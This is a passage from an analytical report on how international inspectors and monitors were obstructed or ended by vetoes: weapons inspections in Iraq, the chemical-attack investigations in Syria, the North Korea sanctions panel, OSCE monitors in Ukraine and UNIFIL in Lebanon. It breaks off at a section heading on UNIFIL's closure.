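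The Iraq Survey Group concluded, in *Regime Strategic Intent* and other chapters of its report, that Iraq's capability to produce weapons of mass destruction was essentially destroyed in 1991. It found no evidence that Iraq had kept long-range Scud-type missiles after that year. Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended but had no written plan to do so. President George W. Bush had gone to war over the weapons themselves, but he emphasised Saddam's intent when the report came out.

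Inspectors can take credit for only part of this. They supervised the destruction of large chemical stocks between 1991 and 1994, but Iraq had declared nearly all of those. In 1991, Iraq itself destroyed most of what it had hidden, apparently to get rid of the evidence before inspectors could find it. The intrusive searches of 1996 to 1998, which led to the eavesdropping, were mostly for weapons that no longer existed, but they helped establish what Iraq had made and how it had lied.

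Whether inspection kept Iraq from rearming is harder to judge. UNMOVIC claimed that it did, but it was assessing its own side's record, and Duelfer also had a stake in that record as UNSCOM's former deputy chairman. The four years without inspectors are the best available test. Between 1999 and 2002, Iraq worked faster on missiles and designed some with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, but none of these reached production. It did not restart large-scale production of chemical or biological weapons, and its ability to restart a nuclear programme continued to decline.

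So inspectors probably did hold back the missile programme, although Iraq also had more to spend while they were away because it was earning more from smuggling and kickbacks. Something else must have kept Iraq from rebuilding its other weapons programmes in those years. The survey group's explanation is that Saddam mainly wanted to end sanctions, and the discovery of a new weapons programme would have ruined his chances. Inspection and sanctions supported each other, since inspection, or the prospect of its return, made discovery likely, and sanctions gave Saddam a reason to fear it.

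### Why Iraq looked guilty

Iraq kept obstructing inspectors for years after it had destroyed the weapons. Saddam wanted sanctions lifted with as little foreign intrusion and loss of face as possible. He also wanted to look strong to enemies at home and abroad, above all Iran, and a full admission would have exposed his weakness. Iraqi officials said that the inspectors would ask for more whatever Iraq did, and that the real purpose of the inspections was to keep sanctions going. South Africa and Libya, by contrast, admitted their past programmes and invited inspectors in, and other governments accepted their declarations.

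Governments took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of guilt. How strong a sign it was depends on how likely an Iraq without weapons was to obstruct:

$$\frac{P(\text{weapons}\mid\text{obstruction})}{P(\text{none}\mid\text{obstruction})}=\frac{P(\text{weapons})}{P(\text{none})}\times\frac{P(\text{obstruction}\mid\text{weapons})}{P(\text{obstruction}\mid\text{none})}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst puts the chance that Iraq has weapons at 50% and expects an Iraq with weapons to obstruct inspectors 90% of the time. If the analyst thinks an Iraq without weapons would obstruct them only 10% of the time, seeing obstruction should raise the estimate to 90%. If Saddam's fears and pride would have led him to obstruct them 70% of the time even without weapons, the estimate should rise only to 56%.

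If we assume that sixteen weeks of searching had a 70% chance of finding any weapons Iraq had, then finding nothing should have lowered the 90% estimate to 73% and the 56% estimate to 28%. When the invasion began, the analyst who saw obstruction as near-proof of guilt would still have thought that Iraq probably had weapons.

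## Investigators vetoed over Syria and North Korea

The UN Security Council set no end date when it created UNSCOM in 1991, so Russia could call for the commission's abolition but could not abolish it alone. The Council's later investigations of chemical attacks in Syria and sanctions violations by North Korea had mandates that lapsed unless the Council renewed them. Any permanent member could therefore end them by vetoing a renewal, as Russia did over Syria in 2017 and over North Korea in 2024.

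### Two bodies for Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, a rebel-held area near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* (2026), and sent them abroad for destruction supervised by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspectorate.

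In April 2014, after reports that helicopters were dropping chlorine on rebel-held towns, the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission. Its inspectors could say whether someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, but not who. On 27 May their convoy set out for Kafr Zeita, a rebel-held town in Hama province. A roadside bomb hit the lead vehicle, and gunmen fired on the convoy as it turned back and briefly detained some of the team. All the inspectors returned safely. After that the mission relied heavily on witnesses it met outside Syria and on samples collected by others, which made its findings easier to dispute.

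In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a separate body, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, to determine who was responsible. According to the mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017), its task was to identify "to the greatest extent feasible" the people, groups or governments behind an attack, but only after the Fact-Finding Mission had determined that one took place. By the end of October 2016 the mechanism had blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for one attack with sulphur mustard.

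Russia still agreed to renew the mandate that November. The renewal came late, though, and Uruguay's ambassador later recalled that six months passed before the mechanism was working properly again.

The mechanism reported its last two findings on 26 October 2017. It blamed Islamic State for another mustard attack, at Umm Hawsh, and said it was "confident" that Syria had released sarin at the rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. That attack killed nearly 100 people, according to Human Rights Watch's *Syria*. The Syrian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Syria rejects report of OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism* (2017) rejected the report as the product of American instructions.

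### Russia's case against the mechanism

Russia's ambassador, Nebenzia (2017), made a more detailed case in *Letter dated 31 October 2017 from the Permanent Representative*. He called the investigation amateurish and complained above all that nobody had visited Khan Shaykhun. Edmond Mulet, who led the mechanism, said that a visit was too dangerous and that his team had enough information without one. It had interviewed over 30 witnesses and reviewed 2,247 photographs and 1,284 video files, according to SCM's *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons*. Nebenzia replied that the inspectors had been given security guarantees, though the ambush of 2014 gave them reason to doubt such guarantees.

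The team visited Shayrat, the government airbase from which the aircraft had allegedly taken off, but took no samples there. It argued that a single sarin bomb would probably have left no trace on such a large base. According to Nebenzia, inspectors already knew where to look, because Syria had declared a chemical weapons store at Shayrat in 2013. But a positive sample would have been ambiguous, since the traces might have come from that old stock. Sampling would therefore have settled less than Russia claimed, but refusing to do it gave the mechanism's critics an easy argument.

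Metal fragments from the crater at Khan Shaykhun resembled parts of a Syrian chemical bomb, and the sarin contained substances typical of Syrian production. However, unidentified people had removed the fragments from the crater, and the investigators accepted that this reduced their value as evidence. Nebenzia suggested that someone had brought the fragments from elsewhere and made the sarin using the recipe Syria had disclosed to the OPCW. That is possible, but the plotters would have needed to make a nerve agent, plant the debris and expose hundreds of people without any witness reporting it.

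The hospital records are harder to explain. Of 247 patients with symptoms of sarin poisoning, 57 had admission times earlier than the attack, some of them at a hospital 125 kilometres away. According to Nebenzia, the investigators attributed this to poor record-keeping in chaotic conditions without investigating further. He objected that such mistakes might affect a few patients but not almost a quarter of them. The anomaly is real but is weak evidence of staging, because people staging an attack would have had good reason to get the times right.

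### Four votes in 24 days

Russia cast its first veto two days before the report came out. Nebenzia told the Council that it should read the findings before renewing the mandate, and that voting first put "the cart before the horse". Britain's ambassador answered that making renewal depend on a report was itself political, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Waiting for the findings would have shown the investigators that their jobs depended on whether a permanent member liked them, although in most settings it is reasonable to read one report before commissioning another.

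| Date in 2017 | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | One-year renewal, proposed by the United States | 11 | 2 (Russia, Bolivia) | 2 (China, Kazakhstan) |
| 16 November | One-year renewal with new wording on methods, proposed by the United States | 11 | 2 (Russia, Bolivia) | 2 (China, Egypt) |
| 16 November | Renewal with the changes Russia wanted, put to the vote by Bolivia | 4 | 7 | 4 |
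| 17 November | 30-day extension, proposed by Japan | 12 | 2 (Russia, Bolivia) | 1 (China) |

Russia's own draft would have sent investigators to Khan Shaykhun and Shayrat and put more emphasis on chemical attacks by armed groups. It would also have praised Syria's "full and profound cooperation", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions*. The draft received four of the nine votes it needed.

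Governments with no obvious wish to protect Syria shared some of the doubts. Egypt voted for renewal in October but wanted investigators to visit the sites and collect their own samples. Ethiopia voted for renewal even though it questioned some of the conclusions about Khan Shaykhun.

Japan's proposal was a good test of whether Russia's main concern was the mechanism's methods. It would have kept the investigators at work for 30 days and given the UN Secretary-General 20 days to propose changes to the mechanism's structure and methods. Russia vetoed it. Nebenzia said he had warned the others that he would not accept a short technical extension and that any renewal had to correct the "fundamental flaws" first, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017). But a government that wanted a better mechanism had little to lose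 from another month. Protecting Syria explains the veto better. Russia had tolerated the earlier findings about chlorine, but sarin was more serious because Syria was supposed to have given it up under a deal that Russia had helped to arrange.

The mechanism closed that night. The Fact-Finding Mission carried on, because it belonged to the OPCW and did not need the Council's permission.

### The delayed visit to Douma

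On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, after what residents described as a gas attack. Three days later Russia vetoed an American proposal for a new body to assign blame. On the morning of 14 April the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets, and the OPCW's inspectors reached Damascus later that day. The rebels had surrendered Douma within days of the attack, so the Syrian government and Russian military police controlled the site when the inspectors arrived.

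Syrian and Russian officials told the inspectors that they could not yet guarantee their safety. On 17 April a UN security team went ahead to check the route. It withdrew from one location because of a crowd and came under fire at a second, where someone also set off an explosive. The inspectors entered Douma on 21 April, two weeks after the attack. Western governments suspected that the delay had given someone time to tamper with the evidence, which Russia denied. Nobody has shown whether the shooting was a genuine security failure in a town that had just changed hands, or was arranged or allowed in order to keep the inspectors out.

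On 13 April the Dutch government expelled four Russian military intelligence officers whom it had caught trying to hack into the networks at the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The Dutch disclosed the attempt in October and said it had failed. Russia denied the accusation. At the time the OPCW was working on both Douma and the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England, so either case may have been the target.

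In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported that it had found no nerve agent in Douma but had reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine there. Two former OPCW employees disagreed with the report. Ian Henderson, an engineer, had concluded in an internal assessment, leaked that May, that someone had probably placed the two gas cylinders by hand rather than dropped them from an aircraft. Brendan Whelan, who had worked on the case early in the investigation, complained that managers had removed doubts from an interim draft, including doubts about whether the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine.

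The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, replied in 2020 that Henderson had supported the mission but not belonged to it, and that Whelan had left before most of the analysis was done. Neither point addresses Henderson's engineering argument. The mission had a better answer in the work of three outside experts it had asked to study the cylinders and damaged buildings, whose calculations were consistent with a fall from the air. A separate OPCW team reached the same conclusion in January 2023. It rejected staging after considering it, and blamed a Syrian air force helicopter for the deaths of 43 people it had identified by name. The evidence therefore favours the official account, but the OPCW would have been in a stronger position if it had published the disagreement and its reply together in 2019.

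### An attribution team that needed no vote in New York

The team that investigated Douma in 2023 existed because OPCW members had bypassed the Security Council. No country has a veto in the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, where a two-thirds majority can decide matters of substance. On 27 June 2018, the Conference voted 82 to 24 at a special session to have the OPCW's staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign blame.

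The Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019. It investigates attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission has confirmed but the joint mechanism never reported on. According to its fifth report (OPCW, 2026), the team cannot compel anyone to hand over information. It also cannot decide that an individual is guilty of a crime or make a final finding that a state has broken the convention. It establishes facts to the standard of "reasonable grounds" and passes its evidence to UN investigators who prepare criminal cases.

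Assad's government never cooperated with the team, which had to work without entering the country. Its first report, in April 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for two sarin attacks and one chlorine attack around the town of Ltamenah in a single week of March 2017, according to Al-Bab (2020). A year later, OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation. By January 2026, the team had identified the perpetrators in seven cases.

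The seventh was a chlorine attack on 1 October 2016 at Kafr Zeita, the town that the convoy had failed to reach in 2014. The Fact-Finding Mission had found that someone used an industrial chlorine cylinder as a weapon there, according to OPCW (2022), but could not say who. After Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024, the new government gave the attribution team full access, for the first time in any of its investigations. The team concluded that a helicopter from Hama airbase had dropped the cylinder near a hospital built into a cave system, injuring 35 people whom the team could name. The OPCW had stored the cylinder since April 2017, so it was still available as evidence after the Council's veto ended a separate investigation. Laboratories could still test its corroded brass valve and check its paint for a marker of exposure to chlorine, and the team used the chemical results to assess claims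 that someone had staged the attack.

Access also let inspectors find chemical weapons that Assad had not declared. In May 2026 they found dozens in the Hama, Homs and Latakia areas, of types resembling those used in Eastern Ghouta, Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, according to Infostart's *Rejtett vegyifegyver-készletekre bukkantak Szíriában* (2026). Arias said the find confirmed the OPCW's earlier judgement that Syria had concealed the real size of its programme. The find also makes Nebenzia's alternative explanation, that the sarin was copied and the fragments were taken from elsewhere, seem less likely, though it does not prove who bombed Khan Shaykhun.

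OPCW inspectors saw the weapons themselves, so the evidence does not depend on the word of the new government, which has an obvious interest in proving Assad's guilt. In August the inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, which Defence24 notes were unfilled. Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, reports that this was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. Syria says it has also handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports. OPCW members restored Syria's voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026), although 19 of the 26 questions that inspectors have raised about its declaration since 2014 were still open.

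### The panel on North Korea

The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after its first nuclear test. After the second test, in 2009, the Council created a Panel of Experts to report on who was breaking the sanctions. The panel had eight experts, including one each from the Council's five permanent members, Japan and South Korea. They analysed tips from governments, investigated arms sales, oil smuggling and cyber theft, and suggested people and companies for the Council to penalise. They also reported where sanctions were delaying humanitarian aid.

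The panel delivered twenty reports over 15 years, the last of them 615 pages long, according to *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea* (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024). All eight members had to agree on the text. Aaron Arnold, a former finance expert on the panel, argues in RUSI's *Russia Just Gutted the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea* that reports approved by Russian and Chinese experts can hardly have been Western propaganda. Governments with little money for enforcement relied on the reports, and others tried to avoid appearing in them.

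Reaching agreement involved constant friction. Chinese and Russian experts often disputed their colleagues' evidence, and in 2021 the Chinese expert added dissenting footnotes to a report. Arnold says the two governments also cut the panel's budget and imposed pointless travel restrictions. He writes that in 2021 Russia also delayed the appointment of experts to four panels on African conflicts, including the one on the Democratic Republic of Congo to which Catalán and Sharp had belonged.

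On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's yearly renewal, which ended the panel on 30 April. Thirteen Council members voted for renewal and China abstained. Nebenzia argued that the West was trying to strangle North Korea and that the panel had been "reduced to playing into the hands of Western approaches" (Davenport, 2024, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*). During the negotiations Russia had proposed that the sanctions themselves should expire each year unless the Council renewed them, but the United States refused.

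That proposal would have let Russia end the sanctions by itself, by vetoing a yearly renewal. The existing sanctions have no end date, and the Council can lift them only by a new vote, which the United States can veto. Russia was right that the Council had hardly adjusted the sanctions since 2017, but Russia had also spent several years blocking Council action on North Korea.

A more immediate reason was the war in Ukraine. Russia voted to renew the panel in March 2022, a month after its full-scale invasion, and again in March 2023. By the next vote it was importing North Korean ammunition and missiles, which UN sanctions forbid. *Russia’s Veto* (CSIS, 2024) cites American and South Korean government estimates of more than 10,000 containers shipped, which could hold over three million rounds. North Korean tankers had also begun collecting oil in Russia's Far East, according to *Russia’s veto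 on UN sanctions monitoring will further embolden North Korea* (Howell, 2024).

The panel had started to look into the arms trade. In its last report, it acknowledged that solid information was scarce and mentioned an allegation that Ukrainian forces had used a North Korean weapon. In April, after the veto, some of its experts travelled to Ukraine to examine missile debris from Kharkiv. They told the sanctions committee that the debris came from a North Korean Hwasong-11, Reuters reported as the panel's mandate ran out. Russia had been protecting an ally when it used its veto over Syria, but this time it was also protecting itself.

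### Eleven governments outside the UN

Western diplomats considered asking the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, to create a new panel. Japan and South Korea doubted that enough members would support the idea. Green and colleagues thought the best remaining option might be an independent office, preferably in a neutral country and with staff from countries that were not American allies.

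In October 2024 eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team instead. Its members are the United States and ten of its allies or close partners: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, and estimated that as many as nine million North Korean artillery and rocket rounds reached Russia in 2024. The second, in October 2025, covered North Korea's cyber theft and its IT workers abroad.

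MSMT published its third report, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), in September. The report says that North Korea keeps between 35,600 and 101,280 labourers in at least 17 countries, nearly all of them in China and Russia, and that they earned the state $450 million to $800 million in 2025. It also says that some of them build military drones in Russia and that Russia disguises others as students. A panel that needed a Russian expert's agreement could not easily have published these findings.

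The estimates are very loose, though. The team puts average wages in Russia at $7,500 a year and says workers in China usually earn less. At $7,500 each, 35,600 workers would earn about $267 million, far below the low estimate of $450 million. IT workers, who can earn up to $10,000 a month, may make up the difference, or the true number of labourers may be well above the minimum.

The team uses information from its members and from public sources. It cannot independently verify every media report it uses, but it expresses "high confidence" in its conclusions. Readers cannot check the intelligence behind those conclusions. The team tries to compensate by notifying governments in advance. It notified 35 countries before the September report and included replies that contained substantial new information.

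North Korea called the team a "ghost group" backed by the United States (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*) and accused it of making the report up (Khaleej Times, 2026, *North Korea rejects sanctions pressure, vows to defend ties with other countries*). North Korea would have rejected any report. It matters more whether the report convinces governments in Africa or South-East Asia that have to decide whether to send North Korean workers home. Arnold predicted that many countries would see evidence from Western governments as propaganda, however clear it was. The eleven governments seem to recognise the problem, since they still ask the Council to restore the old panel (FCDO, *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*).

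### The two replacements compared

| | Investigation and Identification Team (Syria) | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (North Korea) |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Vote of the chemical weapons treaty's members | Agreement among eleven governments |
| Access to the accused state | None until December 2024, full since then | None |
| Main evidence | Its own interviews, laboratory tests, documents and satellite images | Members' intelligence and public sources |
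| Main users | OPCW members and UN investigators preparing criminal cases | Governments that impose their own sanctions |

The Syrian team has a much stronger claim to legitimacy. It was created by the members of a treaty that Syria and Russia had both joined, under that treaty's voting rules, and it has staff from all five of the OPCW's regional groups. This route was open only because the OPCW decides by majority. The ceasefire monitors in Ukraine needed the consent of every member state, and Russia ended their mission in 2022 by withholding its consent. The sanctions on North Korea come from the Security Council, so no treaty conference could take over the panel's work.

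Neither replacement could force the country it was investigating to let it in. The attribution team was able to enter Syria only because rebels overthrew Assad. The lack of access matters less for North Korea, because its ships, labourers and missiles turn up in other countries. The old panel had also worked mainly from evidence outside the country. The new team's biggest loss is the cooperation of governments that used to answer letters from the UN but feel no duty to answer letters from US allies.

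The attribution team collects evidence for possible use in court, so it records who has handled each sample and publishes its reasoning at length. The sanctions team only needs to persuade governments to act. In October 2026 its members and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas labour, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). Those sanctions do not bind China or Russia, where nearly all the labourers are. Only the Security Council could impose new sanctions that bind both countries, and either of them can veto those.

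## Ceasefire monitors in Ukraine and Lebanon

Ceasefire monitors live among the soldiers they report on, so opponents can obstruct them on the ground as well as end their mandate. The monitors in eastern Ukraine came from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 member states include Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Russia ended that mission in 2022 by refusing to renew it. The monitors in southern Lebanon are UN peacekeepers. Their mission is due to stop monitoring on 31 December 2026 because the United States would not support another extension.

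### Unarmed observers in eastern Ukraine

The OSCE's members agreed to send a Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine in March 2014, three days after Russia annexed Crimea. Russian-backed separatists seized towns in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions that spring, and the mission spent most of the next eight years watching the war there. By 2017 it had about 700 unarmed observers.

The mission's hardest task was to monitor two ceasefire agreements signed in Minsk. The second, from February 2015, required both sides to pull heavy weapons back from the front. Large artillery had to leave a zone at least 50 kilometres wide, and the longest-range rockets a zone of 140 kilometres. Observers visited the sites where each side stored its withdrawn weapons, checked which were missing, and searched the zones for any that had come back. They patrolled by day, and fixed cameras covered some of the worst stretches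 of the front at night. Drones flew over places that patrols could not reach.

The mission's daily reports listed shots and explosions by time, direction and estimated distance, but usually did not identify who had fired. A howitzer parked inside the zone was more embarrassing, because everyone knew which side held that ground. Both armies therefore had more reason to hide their weapons from the monitors than their shooting.

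### Checkpoints, jammers and rifles

In 2020 the mission met almost 850 restrictions on its movement, more than two a day, not counting those caused by mines and unexploded shells. About 96% of them happened in separatist territory, according to Ukrinform's *SMM faced freedom of movement restrictions almost 850 times last year* (2021). The Ukraine Crisis Media Center reported that Alexander Hug, the mission's deputy head until 2018, once said the separatists had restricted his monitors six times as often as government forces had.

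| Period | What the mission recorded | Number | In separatist territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Restrictions on movement | Almost 850 | About 96% |
| 2020 | Weapons inside the withdrawal lines | Over 1,800 | About 87% |
| 25 January to 7 February 2021 | Restrictions on movement | 22 | 21 |
| 25 January to 7 February 2021 | Small-arms fire at drones | 4 | 3 |
| 25 January to 7 February 2021 | Probable jamming of drones | 33 | Not separated; drones were flying on both sides |

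The weapons figures come from UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, and the early 2021 figures come from Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM’s freedom of movement restricted 22 times over past two weeks* (2021). Both outlets repeated the mission's own counts.

The separatists' share of the misplaced weapons was probably higher than 87%, since monitors find fewer weapons where they cannot go. If, for illustration, they saw only half as much of separatist territory as of government territory, the true share would be 93%. The mission may have partly made up for this by sending more drones to places its patrols could not enter.

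Fighting is a poor explanation for the restrictions on monitors. After a new truce on 27 July 2020, the average number of ceasefire violations fell from 623 a day to 33, but the OSCE mission wrote that restrictions had not eased in the second half of that year and had "undermined its unity". Since March, the separatists had cited the pandemic in refusing to let monitors cross the front line, so staff on one side could no longer join patrols on the other. The mission at least put the obstruction on record in regular reports, such as the OSCE's *Restrictions to the SMM's Freedom of Movement* (2020).

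Jamming was much more common than gunfire. A soldier has to see a small drone to shoot it, but a jammer can disrupt one from kilometres away. The mission could then report only "probable" interference. Armies also jam signals to stop enemy drones, so the jamming was not always aimed at the monitors. Gunfire was harder to excuse. According to Ukrinform's *Militants fire small arms at OSCE drone in Luhansk region* (2021), someone fired six shots towards a drone near Holubivske, in the separatist part of Luhansk region, on 1 February 2021, during a flight the mission had announced beforehand. Government soldiers shot at drones too.

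On 27 October 2018, the mission lost contact with one of its long-range drones as it followed a convoy of trucks at night near the Russian border. A few hours earlier, the drone had filmed an anti-aircraft missile system in the area. France and Germany said the evidence suggested that Russia and the separatists were responsible. Nobody proved who brought the drone down, but Russia denied supplying the separatists with weapons, and footage of trucks crossing the border at night would have undermined that denial.

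Crowds could also stop patrols. In October 2021 demonstrators gathered outside the monitors' hotel in the city of Donetsk to demand the release of a separatist officer whom Ukrainian forces had captured. Monitors stayed inside for about a week and resumed patrols on 24 October, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE observers elaborate on blocking of patrolling in occupied Donetsk* (2021). The OSCE (2021) recorded 5,523 ceasefire violations between 18 and 31 October, up from 4,193 in the previous two weeks. The real increase may have been larger, since the OSCE may have missed some violations while fewer monitors were out to hear them.

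### The death of Joseph Stone

On 23 April 2017 a two-vehicle patrol set out for Pryshyb, a separatist-held village near the front line in Luhansk region. The mission's chief, Ertuğrul Apakan, recalled in the Kyiv Post that at 11:17 one of the armoured vehicles hit what appears to have been an anti-tank mine on a dirt road. The blast killed Joseph Stone, an American paramedic and the first member of the mission to die on patrol, and injured the two monitors with him, a German and a Czech.

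The OSCE asked the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, an independent body based in Switzerland, to investigate. Its team examined the vehicle and the site and interviewed witnesses. According to the OSCE (2017), the team concluded that September that whoever laid the mine had probably not meant it for the monitors. This is plausible, since any sufficiently heavy vehicle can set off an anti-tank mine.

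The mine still reduced what the mission could see. Monitors afterwards kept to asphalt and concrete roads, so they could not reach many villages and firing positions. Anyone could hide a rocket launcher from patrols by driving it down a farm track.

### Two missions that needed Russia's consent

The OSCE decides by consensus, so any one of its 57 members can block a proposal. The members set this rule aside in 1992 to suspend Yugoslavia, but they have never used that exception to keep monitors in Ukraine. The monitors could claim legitimacy because Russia had approved them, but the consensus rule also let Russia end the mission whenever its mandate came up for renewal.

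Russia first used this power against a much smaller mission. In July 2014 it had invited OSCE observers to two of its own border crossings opposite separatist territory, Gukovo and Donetsk (a Russian town, not the Ukrainian city). About twenty observers counted the people and vehicles passing through, including people in military-style clothing. They could not search cargo, and they saw almost nothing of the rest of the roughly 400 kilometres of border that Ukraine no longer controlled. Smugglers could predict where the observers would be, as they could with the inspectors at the empty railway stations of northern Korea.

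In September 2021 Russia refused to renew the border mission, which closed at the end of the month. Moscow described its original invitation as a goodwill gesture that Ukraine and Western governments had not appreciated. Russia invaded five months later, but the closure did little to conceal the buildup, since commercial satellites were photographing the troops as they gathered.

The main mission's mandate expired on 31 March 2022, five weeks into the full-scale war, after Russia blocked its extension. The mission had already evacuated its foreign monitors and the ceasefire had collapsed, so Russia's refusal affected monitoring less than it affected the local staff who remained to clear offices and look after vehicles, drones and cameras. The separatists declared the mission illegal in April. That month pro-Russian forces seized three of its Ukrainian employees, security assistants Dmytro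 Shabanov and Vadym Golda and interpreter Maksym Petrov. All three carried papers confirming their immunity, according to The Independent's *Concerns grow for 3 OSCE workers jailed since shortly after Russia's invasion*. It reports that Shabanov disappeared for three months and that his interrogators forced him to sign a confession.

A separatist court in Luhansk sentenced Shabanov and Petrov to 13 years each for treason in September 2022. In July 2024 a Russian-installed court in Donetsk sentenced Golda to 14 years for espionage. Russian prosecutors said he had collected information on factories that missiles later hit, according to The Insider's *Germany, France and the UK demand Russia release three Ukrainian former OSCE staff*. The court also ordered 43 of the mission's armoured vehicles confiscated, according to The Insider's Russian edition. The OSCE rejects the charges. Monitors routinely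 record what they see and where, so prosecutors could describe almost any monitor's field notes as evidence of spying.

Russia moved Shabanov and Petrov to prisons in Omsk and Chelyabinsk regions in 2025. Golda last contacted his family on 15 October 2026. Ukraine's foreign minister said in November that Golda was in a prison medical facility in Tambov region, but the Kyiv Independent could not immediately verify this (*Russia reportedly transfers detained Ukrainian OSCE staff member to medical correctional facility*). Britain, France and Germany told the OSCE on 12 November that the men "are not bargaining chips", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Russia’s unlawful detention of former OSCE officials* (2026).

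Their fate will matter if a new ceasefire needs monitors. Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, said in December 2025 that an OSCE mission would be possible only with proper security for its staff, RBC-Ukraine reported. Security measures such as armoured cars would not protect local employees from arrest after foreign staff leave.

### The weapons-free zone in southern Lebanon

The UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) has been in the country since 1978, when the Security Council sent it to confirm an Israeli withdrawal. Its present task dates from the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement backed by Iran. Under Security Council resolution 1701, which ended that war, only the Lebanese army and UNIFIL were to have weapons between the Litani River and the Blue Line, the Israeli withdrawal line the UN drew in 2000.

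UNIFIL was to monitor the ceasefire and help the Lebanese army clear the zone. The resolution also let it use force, within its capabilities, to stop anyone from using its area for hostile activities. In practice the peacekeepers did not search private houses on their own, and the Lebanese army seldom wanted a confrontation with Hezbollah.

Hezbollah's supporters accused UNIFIL's peacekeepers of spying for Israel and sometimes attacked them. Men in civilian clothes blocked patrols and took their cameras and navigation devices. An environmental group, which the United States later sanctioned as a front for Hezbollah, put up posts near the Blue Line, where shipping containers obstructed the peacekeepers' view. In August 2022 the Security Council confirmed that UNIFIL did not need anyone's permission to patrol, and Hezbollah objected. That December gunmen killed an Irish peacekeeper, Seán Rooney,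 in a vehicle on its way to Beirut. A Lebanese military court later convicted five people and acquitted one, and the prosecution's appeal is pending. In February 2025 pro-Hezbollah demonstrators attacked a convoy near Beirut airport, set a vehicle on fire and injured UNIFIL's departing deputy commander.

### Under fire from both sides

Israel invaded southern Lebanon in October 2024, after a year of exchanging fire with Hezbollah, and repeatedly told the UN peacekeepers in UNIFIL to leave their posts near the Blue Line. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the peacekeepers were serving as human shields for Hezbollah. UNIFIL stayed, and that month it counted more than 30 incidents that injured peacekeepers or damaged UN property. It blamed about 20 on Israeli forces and called seven of those clearly deliberate.

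Some of those shots hit observation equipment. On 9 October Israeli soldiers shot and disabled the cameras around a post near the coast. A week later tank fire hit a watchtower near Kafr Kila and destroyed two cameras. On 22 October, according to UNIFIL, soldiers searching houses near Dhayra noticed peacekeepers observing them and shot at the post until the guards withdrew. Shooting at cameras did not make anyone safer, although Israel's concern that peacekeepers might be caught in the fighting was reasonable.

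A ceasefire in November 2024 reduced the fighting. War resumed on 2 March 2026, when Hezbollah attacked Israel in response to the American and Israeli war on Iran. Israel then occupied a strip of Lebanon up to ten kilometres deep. By June, seven peacekeepers had died in four incidents, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 1701 (2006)* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Deaths | Cause | Whom UNIFIL held responsible |
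|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March | 2 | Tank shell | Israeli army |
| 30 March | 2 | Bomb with a tripwire | Most likely Hezbollah |
| 18 April | 2 | Gunfire at a patrol | Presumably Hezbollah, which denied it |
| 3 June | 1 | Explosion inside a UN post | Not determined |

Hezbollah was therefore probably responsible for more of the deaths, but the Israeli army did more to restrict patrols. Between 21 February and 20 June, UNIFIL asked the army to clear 5,273 journeys so that Israeli troops would not fire on them by mistake. The army answered 2,925 of these requests. UNIFIL cancelled or postponed 1,354 journeys, about a quarter, and completed the other 3,919, so it must have made at least 994 without an answer. On two coastal routes Israeli soldiers stopped convoys 69 times and pointed weapons at them 33 times. In April a tank rammed a convoy's lead vehicle, and in June two drones dropped grenades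 near another convoy.

Israel sometimes offered an explanation. After a tank shell severely injured a peacekeeper near Qawzah on 6 March, the army said its crew had misidentified the UN post while responding to Hezbollah fire from nearby. UNIFIL protested to both sides about fighters who positioned themselves near its bases. Such mistakes are likely when a monitoring post is in the middle of a battle. But misidentification would not explain why Israeli soldiers seized radios from a patrol at a roadblock on 6 April.

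The harassment has continued at a lower level since a ceasefire in June. On 10 November 2026, someone fired about a dozen rounds at a UNIFIL patrol near Wadi Jilou, and UNIFIL did not say who, according to Naharnet's *UNIFIL peacekeepers say came under fire in south Lebanon* (2026).

### The decision to close UNIFIL

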